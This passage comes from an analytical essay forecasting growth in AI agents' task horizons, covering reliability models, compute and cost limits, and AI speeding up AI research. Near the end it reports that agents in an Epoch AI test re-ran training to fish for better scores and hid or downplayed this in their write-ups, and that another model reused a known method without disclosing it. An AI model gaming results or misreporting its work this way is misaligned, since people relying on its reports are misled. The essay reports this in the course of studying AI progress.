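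A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce this gap even if the half-life model held exactly for every task. If an agent has a half-life of eight hours on half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the other half, its overall 50% horizon is about 91 minutes and its 80% horizon about 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. Its success rate drops below 80% early because it fails many of the hard tasks, then falls more slowly because most of its remaining successes are on easy ones. At eight hours the agent still succeeds on 25% of tasks, whereas a single half-life of 91 minutes would predict under 3%. Real tasks probably vary this much in difficulty, since METR found that GPT-5 passed some tasks of around two hours on every attempt and failed others on every attempt.

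Ord has since dropped the constant failure rate. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted another researcher's finding that a curve with a falling failure rate fits METR's data better. This curve, known as a Weibull distribution, adds one parameter, k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life model. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as tasks get longer, so the agent does worse on short tasks and better on long ones than the half-life model predicts. Estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. The table applies three curves to GPT-5's original 50% horizon of 137 minutes, using a k of 0.6 for the Weibull curve and METR's fit for the logistic one.

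| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 44 minutes | 2 minutes | 9% |
| METR's logistic | 25 minutes | 29 seconds | 26% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 21 minutes | 7 seconds | 23% |

The logistic and Weibull curves predict nearly the same success rate on eight-hour tasks, but their 99% horizons differ fourfold. Ord gives an example in which the 99% horizons differ 20-fold even though the curves fit the data about equally well, and calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". A company that needs 99% reliability therefore can't use a published 50% horizon to work out how long a task it can safely hand over.

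A k below 1 could mean that agents become less likely to fail once they get past the start of a task, or it could reflect a mix of easy and hard tasks. METR's pass rates can't distinguish between these explanations, because they compare different tasks and don't show when in a run the agent went wrong. Mixed difficulty would produce the same falling curve because the agent fails the hard tasks even at short lengths, and most of its successes at long lengths come from the easy ones. Ord made a similar point in 2025 about people, whose success rate also falls more slowly than a half-life predicts. They may be better at correcting mistakes, or the figures may combine people of different ability.

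A task's length may reflect its overall difficulty rather than the number of steps in a chain. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord's first paper, treats length as a difficulty rating, like the rating of a chess opponent. In the simplest version, the chance of success is h/(h + t), where t is the task's length and h is the agent's 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is then exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon. This model explains the data about as well as the half-life model without assuming any steps. If it is closer to the truth, agents would fail long tasks mainly for lack of skill, so making fewer slips may extend the horizon less than the chain arithmetic suggests.

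### Could reliability make growth faster than exponential?

People can work on a project for years because they find and fix most of their mistakes. An agent that could recover from any error would likewise have no fixed limit on the length of its tasks. If models are steadily approaching that point, their horizons must at some stage grow faster than any exponential. (This is separate from the argument that AI could speed up its own development.)

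The repair formula shows how equal gains in reliability could produce growing gains in task length. If an agent makes errors on 1% of its steps and repairs 90% of those errors, it completes tasks of 693 steps half the time. If each new model repairs another two percentage points, that length rises to 866 steps, then 1,155, 1,733 and 3,466, and the gain per model grows from 25% to 100%. The next model would repair every error, so its task length would have no limit.

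That result depends on repair rates rising by equal percentage points all the way to 100%. If each new model instead halves the share of errors it fails to repair, so that the repair rate goes from 90% to 95% to 97.5%, task length doubles each time and growth is an ordinary exponential. The second pattern seems at least as plausible, because the last remaining errors are likely to be the hardest to notice.

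Some errors also can't be repaired, such as deleting the only copy of a file or paying the wrong person. If one step in 10,000 contains such an error, the agent has at most a 50% chance of completing a task of about 6,900 steps, however well it repairs other errors. Its horizon would then be finite, and further progress would depend on preventing the errors it can't repair.

Little evidence so far suggests that better recovery is speeding up growth. Ord notes that k has hardly changed as models have improved, and that nearly all of the progress has come from a lower failure rate at every task length. If agents were starting to recover from errors more like people do, we might expect k to fall towards 0.37. The stability of k is only weak evidence, because the mix of tasks also affects k, and an agent that repaired more errors at every stage could have a longer half-life with the same k.

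The scenario *AI 2027*, a prominent forecast of faster-than-exponential growth, has overestimated progress so far. According to a commenter in tdko's thread, its curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes that August, and Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, reached only about an hour. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that the 80% horizon for real work inside OpenAI also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario predicted. These misses are evidence against that particular curve, but growth could still accelerate later or more gently.

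When Filan asked in September 2025 whether growth was already faster than exponential, Rein said METR didn't know. His best guess, held with very low confidence, was that horizons had begun doubling steadily every four months. The November 2026 estimate of 3.6 months is close to that guess.

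## What has driven the growth, and can those inputs keep rising?

AI developers have three main ways to lengthen the tasks an agent can finish: pretrain a better model, give it more reinforcement learning, or let it use more computing power (compute) on each task. All three need compute, so growth in time horizons depends partly on how much compute companies can buy and how well they use it.

### How each input lengthens tasks

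In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large collection of text and code. A model that predicts code better has learned more about how programs work, so it makes fewer mistakes at each step of a job. Developers can improve pretraining by using more compute or by using compute more efficiently.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure the second kind of gain. They trained small models using the public training methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, then compared the models on ten fairly easy tests. Better data had the same effect as using 12 times more compute, and better designs and training methods had the same effect as using 3.7 times more. If the two gains multiply, they equal about 44 times more compute over six years, or 1.9 times a year. The figure for frontier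 models may be quite different, because the test models were tiny and the leading companies keep their best methods secret.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful ones. Most pretraining text shows finished work without the false starts. An agent practising on coding tasks has to run its program and try something else when a test fails, so it can learn to repair errors as well as avoid them. Developers also use reinforcement learning to create reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

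More inference compute lets an agent reason for longer and check more of its work. In the adding experiment by Sinha and colleagues, for example, reasoning made a great difference. Extra compute can also allow repeated attempts. If an agent has a 26% chance of completing a task and its attempts are independent, it has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, and if a program can check the results, it can pick out the success. The real gain is usually smaller because agents tend to either pass a given task every time or fail it every time.

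It is hard to say how much each input has contributed, because the inputs depend on one another. Reinforcement learning needs a pretrained model that sometimes succeeds at the task, and extra time to reason helps little if a model hasn't learned to use it.

### Faster growth after reasoning models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight growth curves on four measures of AI capability. For each measure, the researchers fitted the curves to early results, predicted later ones, then added a data point and repeated the process. They judged each curve mainly by its prediction errors over the following six months.

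Progress had sped up on three of the measures: METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and an index of mathematics tests. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means a constant doubling time. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves fit the data nearly as well, so the test can't give a precise rate.

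The fourth measure, based on a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the settings in which companies had been training their models. But the measure also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little data to detect a change reliably.

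Progress sped up mostly on measures of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easiest to use. We would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, but it isn't proof, because models began using more inference compute in the same few months. Either way, a planner shouldn't assume that progress sped up as much on work whose results are hard to check.

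A later analysis in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of posts (nostalgebraist, 2024), split the ECI record by developer. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up only once. nostalgebraist suggests that both changes may have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic later. Others attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents helping with its research. The data are sparse, but if nostalgebraist is right, the overall frontier has had two boosts from a change that each company can make only once.

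### Was reinforcement learning a one-off boost?

In early 2026, some forecasters argued that growth would soon slow because companies could not keep increasing the compute used for reinforcement learning so quickly. Reinforcement learning had used only a small share of training compute, so companies could increase it very quickly by shifting compute from other training. Once it took up a large share, it could grow only about as fast as total training compute.

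If total training compute grows 3.5-fold a year and the share that goes to reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 50% over two years, compute for reinforcement learning grows about 600-fold in that time, or about 25-fold a year. After that, reinforcement learning's share can at most double, so growth in its compute must soon fall back towards 3.5-fold a year.

On this view, models would keep their gains but improve more slowly from then on. Two years of doubling every three and a half months produces horizons about ten times as long as two years of doubling every seven months. In one version of the forecast, the doubling time would return to seven months by the end of 2026.

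That version now looks wrong. The November estimate from Kinniment and colleagues was still 3.6 months. A slowdown that began in the autumn would barely change a trend fitted to many months of releases, but a steady return to seven months over the whole year should have been visible. Others who made the same argument expected noticeable slowing only from 2027, and we can't tell from the November figure whether they are right.

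The forecasters may also have been right about reinforcement learning but wrong about the trend, if another input, most likely pretraining, began driving the growth instead.

### The puzzle over pretraining loss

Developers track pretraining with a number called the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text that it hasn't seen:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th token before seeing it. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity.

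In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that prediction is the main source of a model's intelligence and that other methods mostly make use of it. The paper includes the loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own unpublished code. A German report on the release, KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that solved open mathematics problems. If these losses use natural logarithms, the models' typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

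Most of the recent fall in pretraining loss came suddenly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record of 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times.

OpenAI's models learned to do much longer tasks while their pretraining, measured by loss, hardly improved. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Over roughly the same years, METR's estimates of the time horizon rose about 60-fold, from about 3.5 minutes for an early GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5.

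Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, also reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capability, including on the ECI, with almost no change in loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. On the ECI, 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5. A reader replying to Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, also inferred from Anthropic's chart that Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5 share one pretraining run. If so, the entire difference between them came from later training.

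So capability can rise quickly while loss stays flat. It is unclear why capability didn't speed up when OpenAI's loss began falling much faster in 2026. Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in trend at that point.

METR offered a tentative explanation on 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news report. It suggested that models also differ in how much they gain from writing more output tokens before they finish. Progress in that skill can raise test scores even if the loss barely changes. The balance between pretraining and token use has varied across OpenAI's models over time, and both indices let models write as much as they find useful. Better use of tokens could therefore have driven the scores before 2026 and better pretraining after it, without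 a visible break in the scores.

METR published this as a research note, which gets less review than its reports. The idea is plausible. If it is right, a test that strictly limits how much a model can write should show faster progress from early 2026.

A simpler explanation for the sudden fall is that OpenAI was catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) notes that the company was widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Fixing the problem would have let OpenAI apply all that research and its accumulated compute within a few months. Anthropic's record gives this explanation some support. Its loss kept falling before 2026, and its speed-up that year was less clear than OpenAI's, as we would expect if it had less catching up to do. But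 the two companies used different data, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

Part of the pattern could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects this, though Mowshowitz himself doubts it. OpenAI admits that its test data are limited. One concern is that after GPT-4, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and a comparison that doesn't correct for this would hide some of the progress made in the slow years.

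For a planner, the record is good evidence that pretraining is not exhausted. It is poor evidence that loss will keep falling at 0.156 a year. Researchers usually describe the relationship between loss and compute with a formula of this kind:

L = E + a × C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is the compute used in pretraining, E is a floor that no model can go below, and a and b are constants estimated from experiments. If b were 0.05, ten times as much compute would remove only about 11% of the gap between the loss and the floor. Faster progress than that must come from better data and methods or from a backlog of unused improvements. No one knows where the floor is, and near it a small fall in loss might mean a large gain in ability.

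### Money, chips and power

Compute has grown because companies have spent more on it. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on data centres, equipment and other capital in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*, 2026). Their plans for 2026 total as much as $740 billion, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026).

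That is an increase of about 80% in a year. Three more years at that rate would take the four companies to about $4.3 trillion a year. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the boom has already pushed two of them, Alphabet and Meta, into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in. They can borrow for a time, and AI revenue may grow, but spending can't keep rising by 80% a year for long.

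The best-known forecast of how slower compute growth would affect time horizons is Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). Compute and time horizons both grew about three- to four-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that better methods also depend on compute, because researchers need it for experiments, and conclude that the growth rate of horizons should be proportional to that of compute. Using OpenAI's projections of its own compute, they found that a one-month horizon at 80% reliability could arrive seven years later than if the past trend continued.

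The same rule can be applied to the current rate. If compute growth fell from 3.5-fold a year to 1.8-fold, the logarithm of the annual growth factor would fall by a little over half, and the doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to about 7.7 months. The horizon would still grow about ninefold in two years, instead of 100-fold.

The acceleration since 2024 is the main reason to doubt that rule. Horizons began growing much faster without a matching jump in compute growth, apparently because companies found a better use for the compute they had. They could do so again, so slower spending wouldn't necessarily slow the trend straight away. If they don't, the rule is a reasonable guide.

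Even companies with enough money may be unable to buy what they need. Memory chips are already scarce. Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available memory capacity, according to the market researcher IDC, cited in Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). In China, electricity is abundant, but a shortage of chips limits computing capacity. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of the country's largest AI sites has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee, mainly because Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia.

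In the United States, electricity and sites are harder to secure. Suppose a developer's compute grows 3.5-fold a year and the work its chips do per unit of electricity grows 1.4-fold. Its power demand then grows 2.5-fold a year, so a developer using one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would need more than 15 gigawatts three years later. Utilities rarely add power that fast, and new plants and transmission lines often take longer than three years to build.

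Many communities don't want the data centres either. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures on restricting them and sided against the industry in nearly every one, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents complain about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Developers turned away by one town can try another, so local votes seem more likely to delay construction and raise its cost than to stop it. Even a delay could undermine a forecast that assumes horizons will grow tenfold in a year.

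### Training tasks long enough to learn from

Reinforcement learning faces a further limit that more spending only partly removes. Each attempt at a task may produce only a single pass or fail. If an attempt at a week-long task uses 40 times as much compute as an attempt at a one-hour task, the same amount of compute yields a fortieth as many results to learn from. When an agent fails after a very long run, the result also gives little indication of which step caused the failure.

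A complete lack of successes is probably not the main obstacle yet. Under METR's formula, with the slope fitted to GPT-5, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would succeed on about 19% of tasks that take a person 160 hours, or roughly a month of work. But that average combines tasks the agent nearly always passes with tasks it nearly always fails, and a model learns little from a task when every attempt gets the same score.

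Someone must also create the tasks and write programs that check the results. This is fairly easy for a bug with a known fix, but much harder for a month-long project that could succeed in many ways. A checker that misses faults is worse than no checker, because training will reward the agent for producing them.

Developers can try to work around this by scoring intermediate stages of a long project, or by training models on shorter tasks and hoping they will also notice and fix their errors on longer ones. The rise in horizons to 27 hours suggests that methods like these have worked so far. It is less clear that they will work for projects lasting months, where a bad early decision may not become apparent for weeks.

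### The cost of longer runs

A model may be able to complete a long task but cost too much to use. Suppose a programmer charges $50 an hour, so 27 hours of work costs $1,350. An agent that costs $500 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs an average of $1,000 per success, not counting the cost of checking which attempts failed. If each attempt cost $1,000 instead, the average would be $2,000 per success, which is more than the programmer charges.

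Ord, who proposed the half-life model, divides the cost of running an agent by the time a person would need for the same task. He argues that agents' costs have been rising exponentially along with their horizons, and he found that some models' hourly cost was close to a person's. If longer horizons depend on spending ever more per hour of human work, METR's chart shows what agents can do when cost hardly matters, and a company with a limited budget will see slower progress.

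*Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, takes the opposite view. A commenter on the post proposed checking whether the cost of a run doubles faster than the horizon does. Longer tasks cost more whether people or agents do them. If horizons grow tenfold and the cost of a task at the horizon also grows tenfold, the cost per hour of equivalent human work hasn't changed. The trend becomes unaffordable only if costs keep growing faster than horizons.

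Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year, but the rate varies widely. On one test of PhD-level science, the cost of scoring 75% fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. That is a 750-fold drop, compared with about 47-fold over 18 months at the average rate.

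If long agent tasks get cheaper at the average rate, high costs would delay the use of agents by months. An agent that costs ten times as much as a person, for example, would match the person's cost in about 11 months. Horizons that double every 3.6 months would double about three times in that period, so the longest tasks a company could afford to give agents would be about an eighth as long as the longest tasks agents could do. This estimate is rough because the cost of answering short test questions may fall faster than the cost of work that takes an agent thousands of steps. A company planning to use agents for long projects should therefore forecast what agents will cost separately from what they will be able to do.

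## Could AI's own research work speed the trend up?

AI models improve through better training methods as well as more chips and bigger budgets, and AI agents now do some of the work of finding those methods. If agents speed up AI research, the research produces better agents, which speed it up further. Time horizons could then double in less and less time, even if spending grew no faster than before.

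### The feedback loop and its two brakes

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development (R&D) into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. If agents could do all of this, a company could run as many copies as its chips allowed, day and night. Each improvement they found would make the next generation of agents better at finding more.

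Two things slow this loop. Researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Experiments also need compute. A researcher has to test a new training method on real models, and writing the code ten times faster doesn't make the training run finish any sooner.

Small differences in these brakes can determine whether the loop speeds up or slows down. Suppose that each doubling of capability doubles the speed of research labour, that experiments matter as much as labour, and that compute for experiments stays fixed. Research then speeds up by a factor of only the square root of two, or 41%. If the next doubling of capability needs 30% more research than the last, it takes 8% less time, but if it needs 50% more, it takes 6% longer.

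Real companies add chips and staff every year, which helps offset both brakes. Agents may also reduce the computing time each experiment needs. Tom's Hardware reports on an internal Anthropic test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster in April 2026. If even a small part of that gain carries over to the company's real training code, the same chips can run more experiments.

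### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development comes from METR's study of one company, Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or three times.

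Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, records of compute and headcount, and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed staff about fifteen times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But METR did not try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety.

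METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

The main public number comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficult the test questions are give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well.

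When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offered two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The public numbers alone therefore can't establish that the pace doubled. Most of METR's team settled on that figure partly because of evidence that outsiders can't see. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could help other developers speed up. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

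Anthropic's public statements seem to have understated the speed-up from AI, even though the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and so had a reason to exaggerate. In August, its public risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but adds that those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

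METR has weaker evidence on the cause of the speed-up than on the pace. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old rate. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

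*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck holding back further acceleration. However, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might do so soon. In October 2026, then, AI was mostly speeding up research that still depended on people.

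### A single jump or a lasting change of pace?

One unusually good model, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, can make it look as if progress has sped up. Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scored far above the models before it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that jump, suggests that Anthropic may have trained the model with more compute than the company's usual trend would predict. If so, progress could slow again as compute returns to the trend.

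dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, tested this idea by redrawing METR's published chart with the help of Claude Opus 5.5. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits the points quite well. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks later, to allow time for researchers to benefit from the new model, raises the figure to 1.69. dprkay's own guess is that the pace really has doubled by now, but that for much of 2026 it was closer to 1.5 times the old rate.

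A jump alone probably can't explain the record. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that scores for public models fit a single jump followed by the old rate, but scores for newer, unreleased models don't. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.) So the slope has very likely increased, and the redrawing mainly affects how much.

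Time-horizon measurements give less support to a doubling in the pace of progress. As dprkay notes, steady growth in the index corresponds to exponential growth in horizons, so an index that rises twice as fast should halve the doubling time. In January 2026, before most of the reported speed-up, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. Progress twice as fast would cut that to about 65 days, and progress 1.4 times as fast would cut it to 94. Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of about 110 days in November.

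This doesn't refute METR's assessment of Anthropic. The horizon trend covers public models from all developers, its tasks have changed, and a line fitted to a long period responds slowly to a recent change. But a planner shouldn't halve the 3.6-month doubling time to allow for AI speeding up its own development, because that figure already includes at least part of whatever effect AI had on research in 2026.

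### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, because progress depends on more than their work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that research labour at Anthropic may now be about ten times as fast as it would be without AI. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

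Cotra treats capability as training compute multiplied by the efficiency with which a company uses it. Researchers improve efficiency by finding "compute multipliers", such as a training method that gets the same result with half the compute. Compute has kept growing at its old rate, so multipliers must supply all of the extra progress. If multipliers and extra compute each supplied half of earlier progress, then doubling the overall pace requires multipliers to supply one and a half times the old total, which means improving three times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are uncertain.

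Her next step allows for experiments. She assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, in what economists call a Cobb–Douglas model:

research pace = labour^a × compute^(1−a), with a = 0.5

If compute for experiments follows its previous trend, tripling the pace requires nine times the labour, because the pace rises with the square root of labour. Multiplying the pace by two to three therefore requires four to nine times the labour.

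Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up easy improvements sooner, while the human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Her estimate after several months of this is perhaps ten, which she calls very uncertain. For example, if the extra progress so far means that each new gain takes 30% more research effort, the labour needed rises by a factor of 1.3², or 1.69. The range of four to nine then becomes about seven to 15.

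Cotra uses "ten times as fast" to mean that each researcher thinks, reads, writes and does everything else at ten times normal speed. That would help more than having ten times as many researchers, because large teams spend time coordinating.

The answer also depends heavily on the earlier assumptions. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, without the allowance for harder ideas. In the starting case, the overall pace doubles, multipliers supplied half of earlier progress, and labour has a weight (a) of 0.5.

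| Assumption changed | Speed-up in finding multipliers | Speed-up in labour |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting case) | 3× | 9× |
| Multipliers supplied two-thirds of earlier progress | 2.5× | 6.3× |
| AI alone raised the overall pace 1.8 times | 2.6× | 6.8× |
| Overall pace rose 1.3 times | 1.6× | 2.6× |
| Overall pace rose 3 times | 5× | 25× |
| Labour has a weight of 0.7 | 3× | 4.8× |
| Labour has a weight of 0.3 | 3× | 39× |

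Using the Cobb–Douglas form means assuming that enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. But if a company already has more good ideas than it can test, faster labour would add little, and even an unlimited amount might not double the pace. The speed-up that METR measured would then need another explanation.

Kwa (2026), lead author of METR's original horizon study, worked in the opposite direction, estimating the labour speed-up from how much code people write. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. If coding took half of researchers' time before AI, and AI helped with nothing else, Kwa's model gives a labour speed-up of 8^0.5, or 2.8 times.

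The overall speed-up in labour stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 whether coding is a poor or a good replacement for other research work. If it is a poor replacement, researchers would now spend only 17% of their time coding, so AI must have made coding about 23 times faster for them to produce eight times as much code. If it is a good replacement, they would spend 83% of their time coding, and making coding about five times faster would be enough.

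The quality of the code matters more. Kwa's central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5, but it falls to around two if AI writes 1.8 times as many lines to do the same job and speeds up routine code more than important code. Help with work other than coding would raise the estimate.

With a labour speed-up of 2.8, Cotra's formula gives a search for multipliers about 1.7 times as fast and an overall pace only 1.3 times as fast. The overall figure matches the bottom of METR's range and is close to its figure for all developers. Better models arrived between Kwa's data and METR's October estimate, which may explain some of the gap between 2.8 and ten, but that is a large difference for a few months.

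Cotra points out that her estimate is close to what Anthropic's staff reported. In informal polls on the company's chat system, they said its best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers believed that AI had sped them up by about 20%, but it had slowed them down by about as much.

People may also work much faster without producing much more value. When METR (2026) surveyed AI users, the median answer was that AI had made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. At the same ratio, a 12-fold speedup would raise the value of work about six to eight times.

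If METR is right about the cause, Cotra's conclusion that labour must have sped up by more than overall progress is sound. Her tenfold figure is much less certain, because modest changes to her assumptions give anything from threefold to well over 20-fold.

### Agents doing research alone

Agents do badly when they have to run a research project themselves, which is hard to reconcile with a large labour speed-up. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which agents tried to invent a new training method. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours on graphics chips but no internet access.

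GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over the starting method, apparently by copying techniques it already knew. By a more generous assessment it achieved 35%, but its method made training much slower. Epoch AI's full report (Owen, 2026) puts Fable 5 at 2%, which Owen and Bye do not count as a real improvement.

Both agents also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, although their reasoning showed that they knew this was misleading. Fable 5 wrote that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own repeats out of its write-up entirely. A company that used such agents would need people to check every result, which would use up some of the time saved.

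Epoch AI later tested newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO without disclosing it, while Fable 5.1 tried the method but abandoned it after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original SDPO. Models therefore seem to have trouble carrying out known ideas as well as thinking of new ones.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the less defined job of answering the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives unfamiliar inputs. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded what the agents wrote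 as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

The authors rejected both results, giving them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. But the agents had done all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired broken computing environments, although nine of 11 researchers surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents failed mostly through poor judgment. One planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, saw an encouraging result from the first and stopped exploring after five hours. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments and used less than half of their model budgets. AI reviewers found many of the flaws the human experts later raised, but the agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software,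 failed in much the same ways.

Both studies had few cases. Epoch AI used one invention, and Kirgis and colleagues used two papers, whose authors knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. The standard was also high, since most human research ideas fail too. But the failures were large enough that a more lenient grader would probably have reached the same result.

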